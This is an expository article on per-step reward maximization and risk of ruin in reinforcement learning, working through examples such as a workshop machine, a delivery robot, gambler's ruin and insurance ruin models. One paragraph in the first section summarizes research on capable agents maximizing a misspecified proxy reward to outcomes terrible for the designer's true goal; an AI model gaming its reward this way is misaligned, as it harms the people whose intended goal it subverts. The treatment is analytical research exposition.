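# Per-step reward maximization and the risk of ruin

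## Rewards, returns and states of no recovery

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its rewards. Risk of ruin is an older idea from gambling, insurance and finance. It is the chance that a player or firm loses so much that it cannot continue. When an agent collects rewards over many steps and a single step can end the run, it can earn a good reward at every step and still be heading for a loss it cannot recover from. The fault may lie in the reward, the agent's horizon or its training, but sometimes nothing has gone wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires some formal terms.

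### The decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a) for taking that action. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything about the past that affects what comes next. The agent acts according to a policy, usually written π, which assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action.

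The return adds up the rewards of a run. Most training methods give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each further step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

A reward ten steps further on keeps about 35 percent of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1 percent at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 only r₁ is left, and the agent is myopic. Because returns depend partly on chance, the agent maximizes the expected return. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the expected sum of rewards as the common textbook objective. This expectation is an average over many runs, which in non-ergodic processes differs from the average along one long run. An agent with this objective is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks options by expected value, regardless of their spread.

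The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Under the best policy, a state is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, for whichever action makes that total largest:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′.

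A machine has two states, working and wrecked. On each job, the agent can run a working machine carefully, for a reward of 1 and no risk of wrecking it, or fast, for a reward of 1.5 and a 10 percent chance of wrecking it. A wrecked machine stays wrecked and yields no reward, so V(wrecked) = 0. With γ = 0.9, always running the machine carefully gives V = 1 + 0.9V, so V(working) = 10. Always running it fast gives V = 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9V, so V(working) is about 7.9. The agent that maximizes return therefore runs the machine carefully. The myopic agent compares only the immediate rewards, 1.5 and 1, so it runs the machine fast and wrecks it after ten jobs on average.

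### What counts as ruin

Wrecked is an absorbing state, meaning that the process never leaves it after entering, and such states are the formal model of ruin. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, divides all states into recoverable ones and absorbing ones, from which no sequence of available actions leads back to the starting conditions. Which states are absorbing therefore depends on what the robot can do. For example, an object dropped on the floor is unrecoverable only if the robot arm cannot reach the floor.

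Ruin differs from a large loss in that the system cannot recover from it. In one of Shaik and Venkataraman's tasks, an arm pushed objects around a table. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of runs ending in a trap, with the object out of reach, rose from 10 to 95 percent. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but no runs ended in a trap. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction for gamblers and species in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They argue that even drastic variations differ in kind from ruin as long as the system can recover from them.

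High variance in reward is different from a risk of ruin. The fast setting gives a reward of exactly 1.5 on every job, including the job that wrecks the machine, so the reward per job on a working machine has no variance. A setting that gave 0 or 3 with equal probability and never wrecked the machine would have high variance but no risk of ruin.

Much of the literature on AI catastrophe concerns a different problem, a wrongly specified reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who has a true reward function in mind and an agent that maximizes a proxy for it. A sufficiently capable agent finds outcomes that score well on the proxy and terribly on the true reward. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. Ruin requires neither a faulty reward nor a capable agent. Someone who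 picked the machine's setting at random for each job would wreck it too, in about twenty jobs. The two problems overlap when an owner dreads a wreck but leaves it out of the reward, because that reward is wrongly specified.

Path-dependent exposure is risk that builds up along a sequence of actions and can't be seen in any single step. If εₜ is the chance of ruin at step t, given survival so far, then the chance of surviving T steps is the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_T). If each fast job has a 10 percent chance of wrecking the machine, the chance of wrecking it within seven fast jobs is 52 percent. Some researchers use this product as the objective. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiplies the payoffs, whereas the standard objective adds them.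 *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same product.

An action's risk of ruin can also depend on the state the agent has reached. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, gives an agent a stock of points, with catastrophe at zero. A safe action adds 1 point. A risky one adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise takes away 30, for an average gain of 5.1. At 100 points a loss leaves the agent with 70, but at 20 points the same action carries a 35 percent chance of ruin. An agent that compared only the average gain from the next step would take the risky action in every state. The policy that solves the Bellman equation, with γ = 0.95, takes the safe action in all of the 30 states nearest catastrophe. This agent is risk-neutral and has no special aversion to loss; the equation's term for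 future value is enough to make it cautious.

### The argument

The case against reward maximization can be put in four lines:

1. Training optimizes expected reward, either step by step or summed over a run.
2. Ruin enters that quantity only as reward that stops arriving, or as a finite penalty.
3. Small chances of ruin accumulate along a path.
4. So the trained agent accepts exposure that its owner would refuse.

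Premise 3 follows from arithmetic, provided the chances do not shrink quickly during the run. The disagreements start with Premise 2, because both forms it mentions can work well or badly depending on the numbers.

An end to reward is a loss only if the rewards were worth having. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealized agent that knows its environment perfectly, and treats death as an absorbing state with reward zero. It proves that the agent avoids certain immediate death if all other rewards are non-negative and it has something to gain by living, and seeks death if they are all negative. The same reversal occurs with the workshop machine. If 2 is subtracted from both working rewards and the wrecked state stays at 0, careful running is worth −10 and fast running −2.6. Fast running is now better because a wreck ends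 the negative rewards.

A penalty has to be large enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a four-state example in which every move costs 1, the goal lies two moves away and an unsafe absorbing state lies one move away. If stepping into the unsafe state costs no more than any other move, the best policy goes straight there, for a total of −1 instead of −2. Any penalty above 2 reverses the choice. Their general threshold is

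(R_min − R_max) × D / C

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, D is the longest expected time to finish, and C measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of finishing safely. In the example this comes to (−1 − 0) × 2 / 1 = −2. As actions come to matter less, C falls towards zero and the necessary penalty grows without limit. Designers cannot simply pick an enormous number either, since Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that oversized penalties slow down learning.

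Taleb and colleagues reject a finite penalty for systemic harms such as extinction, though they leave the choice to risk personal ruin to individual preference. They argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite gain. This is clear enough as advice to avoid a whole class of actions, but it fails as an objective when no option is perfectly safe. A one-in-a-million chance of ruin and an even chance both score minus infinity, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Discounting also makes the infinite loss finite. At γ = 0.9, losing 1 on every step forever amounts to a total discounted loss of 10.

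The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto underlies this dispute. It holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which it holds. The goal, expressed as preferences over possible histories, must satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth governs how a preference between two futures changes when the same step precedes both. The axiom relevant to ruin is continuity. Suppose an owner prefers a good year to an ordinary one, and an ordinary one to bankruptcy. Continuity requires that the owner value some gamble between the good year and bankruptcy exactly as much as the ordinary year.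 If the owner refuses every chance of bankruptcy, however small, no such gamble exists, and no reward function of this kind represents the owner's goal. An owner who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of bankruptcy for a good enough year may well satisfy the axiom. For that owner, a finite penalty for bankruptcy is appropriate, but its size is hard to determine.

### Four cases

An agent that runs into ruin may have got there in any of four ways, and they call for different remedies.

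The objective may leave out ruin, so that nothing the agent maximizes changes when the machine breaks. This is true of the myopic agent, because it counts only one step and all the losses from a wreck come later. It can also be true of a far-sighted agent. If each wrecked machine is replaced for free and the rewards continue, running fast is worth 15 and running carefully is worth 10. The fault lies in premise 1 if the objective covers only one step, and in premise 2 if the reward leaves out the wreck.

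Ruin may be discounted away. The loss is in the sum, with too little weight to matter. At γ = 0.5 the workshop agent values fast running at 2.7 and careful running at 2, though nothing about the machine has changed. This concerns premise 2, since what shrinks is the size of the lost reward or the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) asks how large a penalty has to be to survive the discount. An unsafe state there is absorbing and pays −C on every step. If an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, and a safe action lets the agent stay safe for ever, then comparing the best that the unsafe action can earn with the worst that the safe one can earn gives

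C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ruin is 20 steps away, C must exceed about 7.2 when γ = 0.9 and a million when γ = 0.5.

An agent may also assess the risk of ruin correctly and accept it. Suppose a fast job has a 1 percent chance of wrecking the machine, and the owner will scrap it after 20 jobs in any case. Without discounting, fast running earns 27.3 on average and careful running earns 20, but fast running carries an 18 percent chance of losing the machine early. An owner with many machines would accept that risk, but an owner whose business ends with this machine, the kind premise 4 is about, might not. In other cases, ruin is coming whatever the agent does. Chen also tested declining environments, in which even the safe action loses ground. In one of them, the safe action loses 16 points a step and the risky one loses 18 on average, yet the optimal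 policy gambles in the 16 states nearest catastrophe because only a win can delay it. The states nearest catastrophe showed the same pattern in all 69 declining configurations.

The last possibility is that the agent never learned about ruin, even though the objective may be faultless. In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of a wreck and γ = 0.9, careful running is better. But ten fast jobs in a row go by without a wreck about 35 percent of the time, and a learner with only that experience estimates the value of fast running at 15, nearly twice its true value. This failure concerns premise 1, because training maximizes expected reward only as well as the agent can estimate it. Plaut and colleagues point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially try everything. If the environment resets after each episode, a learner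 that wrecks loses only one episode and gains the missing information. In the tasks of Shaik and Venkataraman, agents without resets stopped learning once they fell into a trap.

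## Immediate reward, summed reward and the value of surviving

As with the workshop machine, an agent counts the rewards it would lose to ruin only if it is far-sighted and the state records whether it still exists. Baumann and colleagues' opening example, a delivery robot, is simple enough to show exactly how much difference this makes.

### The delivery robot

The robot earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route avoids the crowd, takes 20 steps and earns 80. If a destroyed robot earns nothing for its last trip, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 per trip. The myopic agent takes the direct route every time because 89.1 is more than 80.

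Now suppose the robot has n trips to make and must use the same route for all of them. The safe route earns 80n. The k-th direct trip pays 90 only if the robot has survived k trips, which has probability 0.99ᵏ, so the expected total for the direct route is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

At 22 trips the direct route is still ahead, 1,767 to 1,760. At 23 trips the safe route takes the lead, 1,840 to 1,839, and keeps it. The direct route's total can never exceed 8,910, however long the robot is in service, while the safe route's total grows without limit.

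An agent that chooses a route before each trip can do better than either fixed plan. Backward induction finds its best policy by solving the last trip first and working back. If W is the expected total from the trips after the current one, the direct route is worth 0.99 × (90 + W) and the safe route 80 + W, so the direct route is better when W is below 910. W is 852 with 10 trips to follow and 933 with 11, so the agent takes the safe route until 11 trips remain, then switches to the direct route. Over 100 trips, this policy earns 8,053 on average, compared with 8,000 for always taking the safe route and 5,649 for always taking the direct one.

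The policy also carries a 10 percent chance of losing the robot during the last 11 trips. Taking that risk is right if the robot is worthless after its final delivery. If the owner could sell it or keep using it, W should include its remaining value, and a robot worth more than 910 at the end would never enter the crowd. When a policy gambles near the end of the horizon, the designer has often left out value that comes later.

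Comparing the routes by number of trips favours the safe one, because a direct trip takes half as long. In a fixed period, the robot can make twice as many direct trips. The safe total overtakes the direct total only after about 1,900 time steps, which is enough for 95 safe trips or 190 direct ones.

The robot example supports a narrower claim than the paper's main one. Baumann and colleagues argue that the expected sum of rewards is a poor objective when a single agent's long-run performance matters. In the robot story, though, the faulty objective is the average reward per trip, and they themselves conclude that short-term averages mislead. Maximizing the expected sum leads the robot to take the safe route once the run is long enough. Their coin-tossing game, in which winnings multiply, is a better test of the main claim.

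### Discounting as a shorter life

If there is no final trip and the agent discounts by γ per trip, always taking the safe route is worth 80 / (1 − γ) and always taking the direct route is worth 89.1 / (1 − 0.99γ). The safe route is better only if γ exceeds 9.1 / 9.9, or about 0.919. Below that, the agent takes the direct route on every trip, and with probability 1 someone eventually destroys it. The agent knows the exact risk but takes the direct route because it discounts the future rewards it would lose.

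The threshold is far higher, about 0.9992, if γ applies to each time step, because the safe route then also delays all later deliveries. The experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* used 0.99 per step, which was reasonable for simulated robots that fall over within a few steps of a mistake. With the same setting, the delivery robot would go through the crowd.

This behaviour seems less strange if γ is read as a chance of survival. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on Sozou's (1998) result that a risk-neutral agent should weight a future reward by its chance of surviving to collect it. If the hazard per step is constant and known, that weight is γᵗ, where γ is the chance that the run continues for another step. A robot with γ = 0.9 behaves as if there were a 10 percent chance of its owner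 withdrawing it before each further trip, and the crowd's 1 percent matters little by comparison. At the threshold of 0.919, the robot acts as if it had about 12 trips left, close to the 11 in the finite case.

This background hazard is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't represent a danger that the agent could avoid. A designer might try to represent the crowd by lowering γ from 1 to 0.99, without including a destroyed state. The agent would then compare 90 with 80 on every trip, discount both routes equally, and always take the direct one.

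An agent that is unsure of the hazard should discount differently from one that knows it. Fedus and colleagues show that if the agent's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight on a reward t steps away is 1 / (1 + kt), which is called hyperbolic discounting. With a mean hazard of 0.1 per step, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 9 percent of its value. With a known hazard of 0.1, it would keep about 0.005 percent. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore makes the agent care much more about distant ruin. The drawback is that its preferences can reverse with time, so it may plan to take the safe route next month and change its mind when next month comes.

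Setting γ close enough to 1 makes an agent far-sighted, but how close it must be depends on the decision process. Any process with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor, called the Blackwell threshold, above which every optimal policy is also optimal for all factors still closer to 1. For the robot, with time counted in trips, the threshold is 0.919. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions with random transitions in which 1 / (1 − γ) at the threshold is on the order of 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states, or about a million for 60 states. The time needed to compute an optimal policy also grows with 1 / (1 − γ), so a far-sighted enough policy may take too long to find.

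### Caution and gambling near a catastrophe

The robot faces the same 1 percent risk on every direct trip. In Chen's model, the danger depends on how close the agent is to zero points, so the same objective produces more varied behaviour. The agent's reward is the change in its stock of points, and the catastrophe at zero has a fixed negative value. Chen solved 495 configurations of the model, varying the payoffs, the odds, the discount factor and the penalty for catastrophe. On average, both actions gain points in growth configurations and lose points in declining ones, and the risky action has the larger gain or loss.

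In the growth example described earlier, where a loss takes away 30 points, the agent gambles only when it has at least 31. A loss therefore leaves it with at least 1 point, so it never reaches catastrophe. After a loss, it climbs back one point at a time, but it gives up an average of 4.1 points per step during the climb.

Some of this caution depends on the penalty, which Chen set at 100 points in the example. Solving the Bellman equation with the same numbers shows that playing safe in all 30 states nearest the edge is optimal only if the penalty is at least about 33 points. With a slightly smaller penalty, the agent gambles when it has 7 points. Climbing safely from there to 31 takes 24 steps, and discounting reduces the value of getting there that late, whereas a single win covers the distance at once.

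The pattern reverses in declining configurations, where no policy escapes catastrophe and, near the edge, only a win can delay it. In the example given earlier, the risky action gains 30 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 50, and catastrophe carries a penalty of 100,000. With γ = 0.95, each step of delay reduces the discounted penalty by 5 percent, or about 5,000 points at first, while the risky action loses only 2 points more than the safe one on average. Chen calls this the hail Mary effect. It depends on discounting, because postponing a certain loss would otherwise have no value in itself. A larger penalty makes the gamble more attractive.

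Biologists reached a similar idea decades earlier. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* traces it to experiments by Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, small birds that preferred a steady feeder when they were gaining energy and a variable one when they were running short. The same paper reports a later correction by Lim and colleagues, who argue that the preference varies continuously and that animals should become indifferent to risk when their reserves are very low or very high. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* describes the evidence from animals as mixed. In its experiment, rats avoided variable food patches when travel between patches was short and became indifferent to risk, rather than risk-seeking, when it was long.

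Chen also measures how unevenly the agent's future value responds to losses and wins. The measure, λ, is the drop in V after a loss divided by the rise in V after a win. Far from catastrophe it settles at a plateau:

λ = (z⁻ʳ − 1) / (1 − z), where γ × [pz + (1 − p)z⁻ʳ] = 1 and z lies between 0 and 1

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win. The possibility of catastrophe lowers value compared with a world that had none, and z describes how this shortfall changes. A win moves the agent away from the edge and multiplies the shortfall by z, while a loss multiplies it by z⁻ʳ. In the growth example z is about 0.6, so a win cuts the shortfall by 40 percent and a loss increases it by 89 percent, which gives a plateau of 2.23. The formula matched 343 growth solutions with a median error of 0.14 percent.

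Chen draws a structural parallel between this figure and prospect theory, the psychological theory in which people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains of the same size. Chen does not offer the parallel as an explanation of human behaviour. In the model, bets with equal wins and losses already give a plateau of 2.14 when p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95. Unequal payoffs added less than the boundary did in every combination tested. The scale of the payoffs and the penalty for catastrophe both drop out of the formula, and varying the penalty across 12 configurations did not change the plateau.

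The plateau describes the region where the agent always takes the risky action, because changes in future value there are small compared with the immediate gain. It therefore does not measure caution. It also rises as the agent becomes more short-sighted. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.95, the formula gives about 5.8, and as γ approaches 0 the plateau grows without limit, even though a fully myopic agent in the growth example gambles in every state.

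These results come from solving the equation with known odds. To test whether an agent could learn the same behaviour, Chen used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience alone. After 500,000 episodes, the learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the declining one, and both the cautious and gambling zones appeared. The setup favoured learning, because the agent acted at random half the time, started from random states, and began a new episode after every catastrophe. Random noise in the transitions, up to half the size of a loss, moved the plateau by less than 10 percent, but the model still has only one dimension, two actions and one edge.

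### How large a penalty has to be

In Chen's growth example, any penalty above about 33 produces the same policy, and the agent never incurs it. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind for systems without randomness. In some states, the system has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. If the time from such a state to failure has an upper limit, then above some finite penalty the optimal policies no longer change with the penalty, and they are the best of the policies that avoid failure wherever possible.

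As in the penalty formula given earlier, the minimum penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's horizon. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot drives along a shelf, losing 1 point per unit of time on most of it, and would gain 1 point per unit of time while falling off. With a horizon of one time unit, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit and about 295 if it lasts five. They therefore advise attaching the penalty to the earliest sign of unavoidable failure, which here is going over the edge rather than hitting the floor.

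The necessary penalty also depends on the ordinary rewards. In a simulated satellite task with γ = 0.6, any penalty above zero was enough when the satellite earned a reward only for settling at its target. When it earned 1 point per step for being near the target height at any speed, the necessary penalty was 111, because the satellite could collect points on its way to a crash.

Randomness adds another factor, which the delivery robot shows clearly. Let ε be the chance of destruction on a direct trip and K a one-off penalty, charged when it happens. The direct route earns 10 − 90ε more than the safe one in immediate reward. Against this the agent sets an expected loss of ε × (K + γV), where V = 80 / (1 − γ) is the value of continuing on the safe route. The agent chooses the safe route if

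K > 10/ε − 90 − 80γ / (1 − γ)

The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for three levels of risk. "None" means that the lost deliveries are enough to deter the robot.

| Risk per direct trip | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 | 830 | 190 | none |
| 0.1% | 9,910 | 9,830 | 9,190 | 1,990 |
| 0.01% | 99,910 | 99,830 | 99,190 | 91,990 |

Each time the risk falls by a factor of ten, the penalty needed to keep the robot out of the crowd grows by a factor of about ten or more. This is a problem if the penalty is meant to guarantee that the robot stays out, because the designer then needs to know the smallest risk the robot will ever face. If the penalty instead represents what the robot is truly worth to its owner, say 2,000 points, then an agent with γ = 0.9 that accepts a risk of 0.1 percent per trip has made the right decision by the owner's own figures.

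Some designers scale the penalty to the discount factor, γ. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a safety filter, a separate policy that corrects unsafe actions, with a reward of 1 for each safe step and −1 / (1 − γ) for a failure. The penalty is then as large as the total discounted reward for an endless run of safe steps. This works well when staying safe is the only goal, but it is less reliable when there is a competing reward for deliveries. Scaling the same rule to the robot's largest reward gives a penalty of 90 / (1 − γ), which keeps the robot out of a crowd with a 1 percent risk only if γ is above about 0.83.

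### Whether a correct penalty is enough

A defender of reward maximization can reply that all these failures are mistakes in the reward, and that the correct penalty would fix them. This is true in many cases. Even the myopic robot stays out of the crowd if destruction carries an immediate penalty of more than 910.

Experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues also support this. Their agent estimated the penalty while it learned its task, from the gap between the highest and lowest values it had seen so far. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1, a standard algorithm and two algorithms with explicit safety constraints all learned short, risky routes. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned somewhat lower returns. In a grid with lava, the agent learned larger penalties as its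 movements became more random. They define a safe policy as one that minimizes the chance of an unsafe ending whatever the task rewards are, so an owner who would accept a small risk for a large gain would find such an agent too cautious.

The reply is weaker when ruin is delayed. Suppose a bad encounter in the crowd leaves the robot working normally for 20 trips and then destroys it. At γ = 0.9, deterring even a single direct trip now takes a penalty of about 7,400, where 190 was enough before. No penalty is large enough to deter the myopic agent, because it gives zero weight to anything after the current step.

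A constant penalty also can't reproduce the best policy when the horizon is finite. The myopic robot always takes the direct route if the penalty is below 910 and never takes it if the penalty is above 910. For the robot to switch to the direct route when 11 trips remain, the penalty has to shrink during the run, as W does. But a designer who can supply W for every trip has already solved the far-sighted problem and doesn't need a myopic agent.

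Owners who want to allow limited risk face a related difficulty. At γ = 0.9 and a penalty of exactly 190, the two routes are worth the same, so every mixture of them is equally good. Slightly below 190 the agent always enters the crowd, and slightly above it never does. No penalty makes one particular mixture best, such as the one with a 5 percent chance of losing the robot over its lifetime. Massiani and colleagues give a similar two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks where some risk is allowed. Owners can set such a limit directly with a budget on expected cost.

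The guarantee also weakens under entropy regularization, a popular technique that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty then reproduces the safe policy exactly, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including unsafe ones. A large enough penalty can make unsafe actions arbitrarily rare. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training avoids failure. The bonus for variety also helps by drawing the agent away from states with few safe actions left.

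Raising the penalty without limit brings back the problem with infinite losses. As *The Weakest Link* (2026) also notes, every policy scores minus infinity when none can satisfy the constraint. A large finite penalty at least steers the agent towards the smallest available risk. All of these calculations treat the 1 percent risk as known. If the robot has to learn the risk from experience, the penalty doesn't affect what it learns until something goes wrong.

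## How the probability of ruin accumulates

If the risk of ruin is a constant ε per step, as on the delivery robot's direct route, the chance of surviving T steps is (1 − ε)ᵀ, or about e^(−εT) when ε is small. At 0.1 percent per step, the chance of ruin is 9.5 percent within 100 steps, 63 percent within 1,000 and 99.3 percent within 5,000. An agent that never stops is certain to be ruined eventually, however small ε is.

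Ruin is not certain if the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 0.1 percent and each step's risk is 1 percent smaller than the last. Over infinitely many steps, the risks add up to 0.1, and the chance of ruin is about 9.5 percent. Growing reserves can have this effect, because each gain moves the agent further from ruin. Ruin theory provides methods for calculating how much protection a given reserve offers.

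### The gambler's ruin

Blaise Pascal put an early version of the problem to Pierre de Fermat in 1656, and Christiaan Huygens published one a year later. A gambler with n units of money bets one unit per round, wins with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and stops when the money is gone. Let uₙ be the chance of eventual ruin. After one round the gambler has either n + 1 or n − 1 units, so

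uₙ = p uₙ₊₁ + q uₙ₋₁

Because p + q = 1, this rearranges to

uₙ − uₙ₊₁ = (q/p) × (uₙ₋₁ − uₙ)

Each extra unit of capital therefore reduces the risk by q/p times as much as the unit before it. With no capital, ruin has already happened, so u₀ = 1. If p is greater than q, the risk tends to zero as capital grows, the reductions add up to 1, and

uₙ = (q/p)ⁿ

Guilmant, Luca and colleagues (2026), in *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games*, work through the case p = 3/4, where each extra unit divides the risk by three. If the gambler also stops on reaching a target of N units, adding up the same reductions gives

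uₙ = [(q/p)ⁿ − (q/p)ᴺ] / [1 − (q/p)ᴺ]

or 1 − n/N in a fair game. As N grows, this tends to 1 whenever p is one half or less. A gambler with no edge and no stopping point goes broke with certainty.

A gambler who bets 1 unit at a time and wins 51 percent of rounds has a 13.5 percent chance of ruin with 50 units and a 1.8 percent chance with 100, since doubling the capital squares the probability. Doubling the edge has almost the same effect, so a gambler who wins 52 percent of rounds has a 1.8 percent chance of ruin with only 50 units. Larger stakes raise the risk. Betting 5 units at a time with 50 in hand is equivalent to betting 1 with 10, which gives a 67 percent chance of ruin at a 51 percent win rate. The Kelly rule addresses the separate question of which stake makes wealth grow fastest.

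### Premiums, claims and Lundberg's bound

An insurer is a gambler whose wins are steady and whose losses vary in size and timing. The standard model goes back to Filip Lundberg in 1903, and also carries the name of Harald Cramér, who developed it. The insurer starts with reserves s and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random, λ of them per unit of time on average, with independent sizes X₁, X₂ and so on. After time t, when N(t) claims have arrived, the surplus is

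S(t) = s + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t))

Ruin occurs the first time the surplus falls below zero. If the mean claim is μ, the insurer pays out an average of λμ per unit of time. The safety loading θ is the proportion by which premiums exceed this average, so c = (1 + θ)λμ. *Company Value with Ruin Constraint in Lundberg Models* (Hipp, 2018) assumes that θ is positive, which actuaries call the net profit condition. Under this condition, the insurer has some chance of surviving forever, and if it does, its surplus grows without limit.

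Lundberg's bound limits the ruin probability ψ(s) without requiring an exact solution:

ψ(s) ≤ e^(−Rs)

The number R is the adjustment coefficient, the positive solution of

1 + (1 + θ)μR = E[e^(RX)]

With this choice of R, the expected value of e^(−RS(t)) stays at its starting value, e^(−Rs), because the effect of premiums balances the effect of claims. At ruin the surplus is negative, so e^(−RS(t)) exceeds 1. The probability of ruin therefore cannot exceed e^(−Rs). The gambler's formula is the same result with R = ln(p/q). It holds exactly because a gambler who loses one unit at a time goes broke at zero, where e^(−RS(t)) equals 1.

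If claims follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the equation gives R = θ/(1 + θ), and the exact ruin probability is e^(−Rs)/(1 + θ). With a 10 percent loading, R is 1/11. An insurer with reserves equal to 50 average claims then has a 0.97 percent chance of ever being ruined, while Lundberg's upper bound is 1.06 percent. The table shows how the exact probability varies.

| Reserves | 5% loading | 10% loading | 20% loading |
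|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| 10 | 59% | 37% | 16% |
| 25 | 29% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 8.8% | 0.97% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.01% | below 0.00001% |

At a 10 percent loading, every extra 25 units or so of reserves cuts the risk by a factor of ten. The loading matters just as much, and an insurer has to estimate it. If an insurer with reserves of 50 believes its loading is 10 percent when it is 5 percent, it faces nine times the risk it calculated.

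The bound also requires large claims to be rare enough that E[e^(RX)] is finite. Under a Pareto distribution, which actuaries use for very large losses, this expectation is infinite for every positive R, so there is no adjustment coefficient. If Pareto claims also have mean 1 and exceed x with probability 1/(1 + x)², then with a 10 percent loading the ruin probability eventually falls only in proportion to 1/s, and reducing it to 1 percent requires reserves of more than 1,000. Two insurers with the same premiums and average claims can therefore need reserves that differ by a factor of twenty.

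### De Finetti's dividend problem

An insurer that survives forever in this model accumulates an unlimited surplus, which no real company does. As Thonhauser and Albrecher recount in *Dividend maximization under transaction costs in the compound Poisson risk model*, this led Bruno de Finetti to propose a different objective in 1957. In his version, the insurer pays dividends to shareholders out of the surplus and chooses the payments to maximize their expected discounted total until ruin. In reinforcement learning terms, dividends are the rewards and ruin is an absorbing state with zero reward.

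De Finetti solved the problem for a surplus that moves up or down by one unit at each step. The best policy in that case is a barrier strategy, in which the insurer pays out everything above a fixed level b and keeps the rest (Loeffen, 2008, *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem*). *Convexity and smoothness of scale functions and de Finetti's control problem* (2008) reports that Hans Gerber later proved the same for Lundberg's model with exponential claims.

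Ruin is certain under a barrier. The reserves never exceed b, so claims have at least some fixed chance of wiping them out in every unit of time, and the chance of surviving T units shrinks towards zero, as in the product at the start. Hipp states the result for every starting surplus, assuming a positive discount rate, no dividends after ruin and the net profit condition, which means that premiums exceed expected claims. In Hipp's numerical example, claims are exponential with mean 1 and arrive on average once per unit of time, and the premium rate is 2. With reserves of 2 and no dividends, the insurer would have an 82 percent chance of surviving for ever. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the best policy is a barrier at about 9.2, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. *Some Optimisation Problems in Insurance with a Terminal Distribution Constraint* (2022) also notes that optimal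 dividends lead to certain ruin in many settings.

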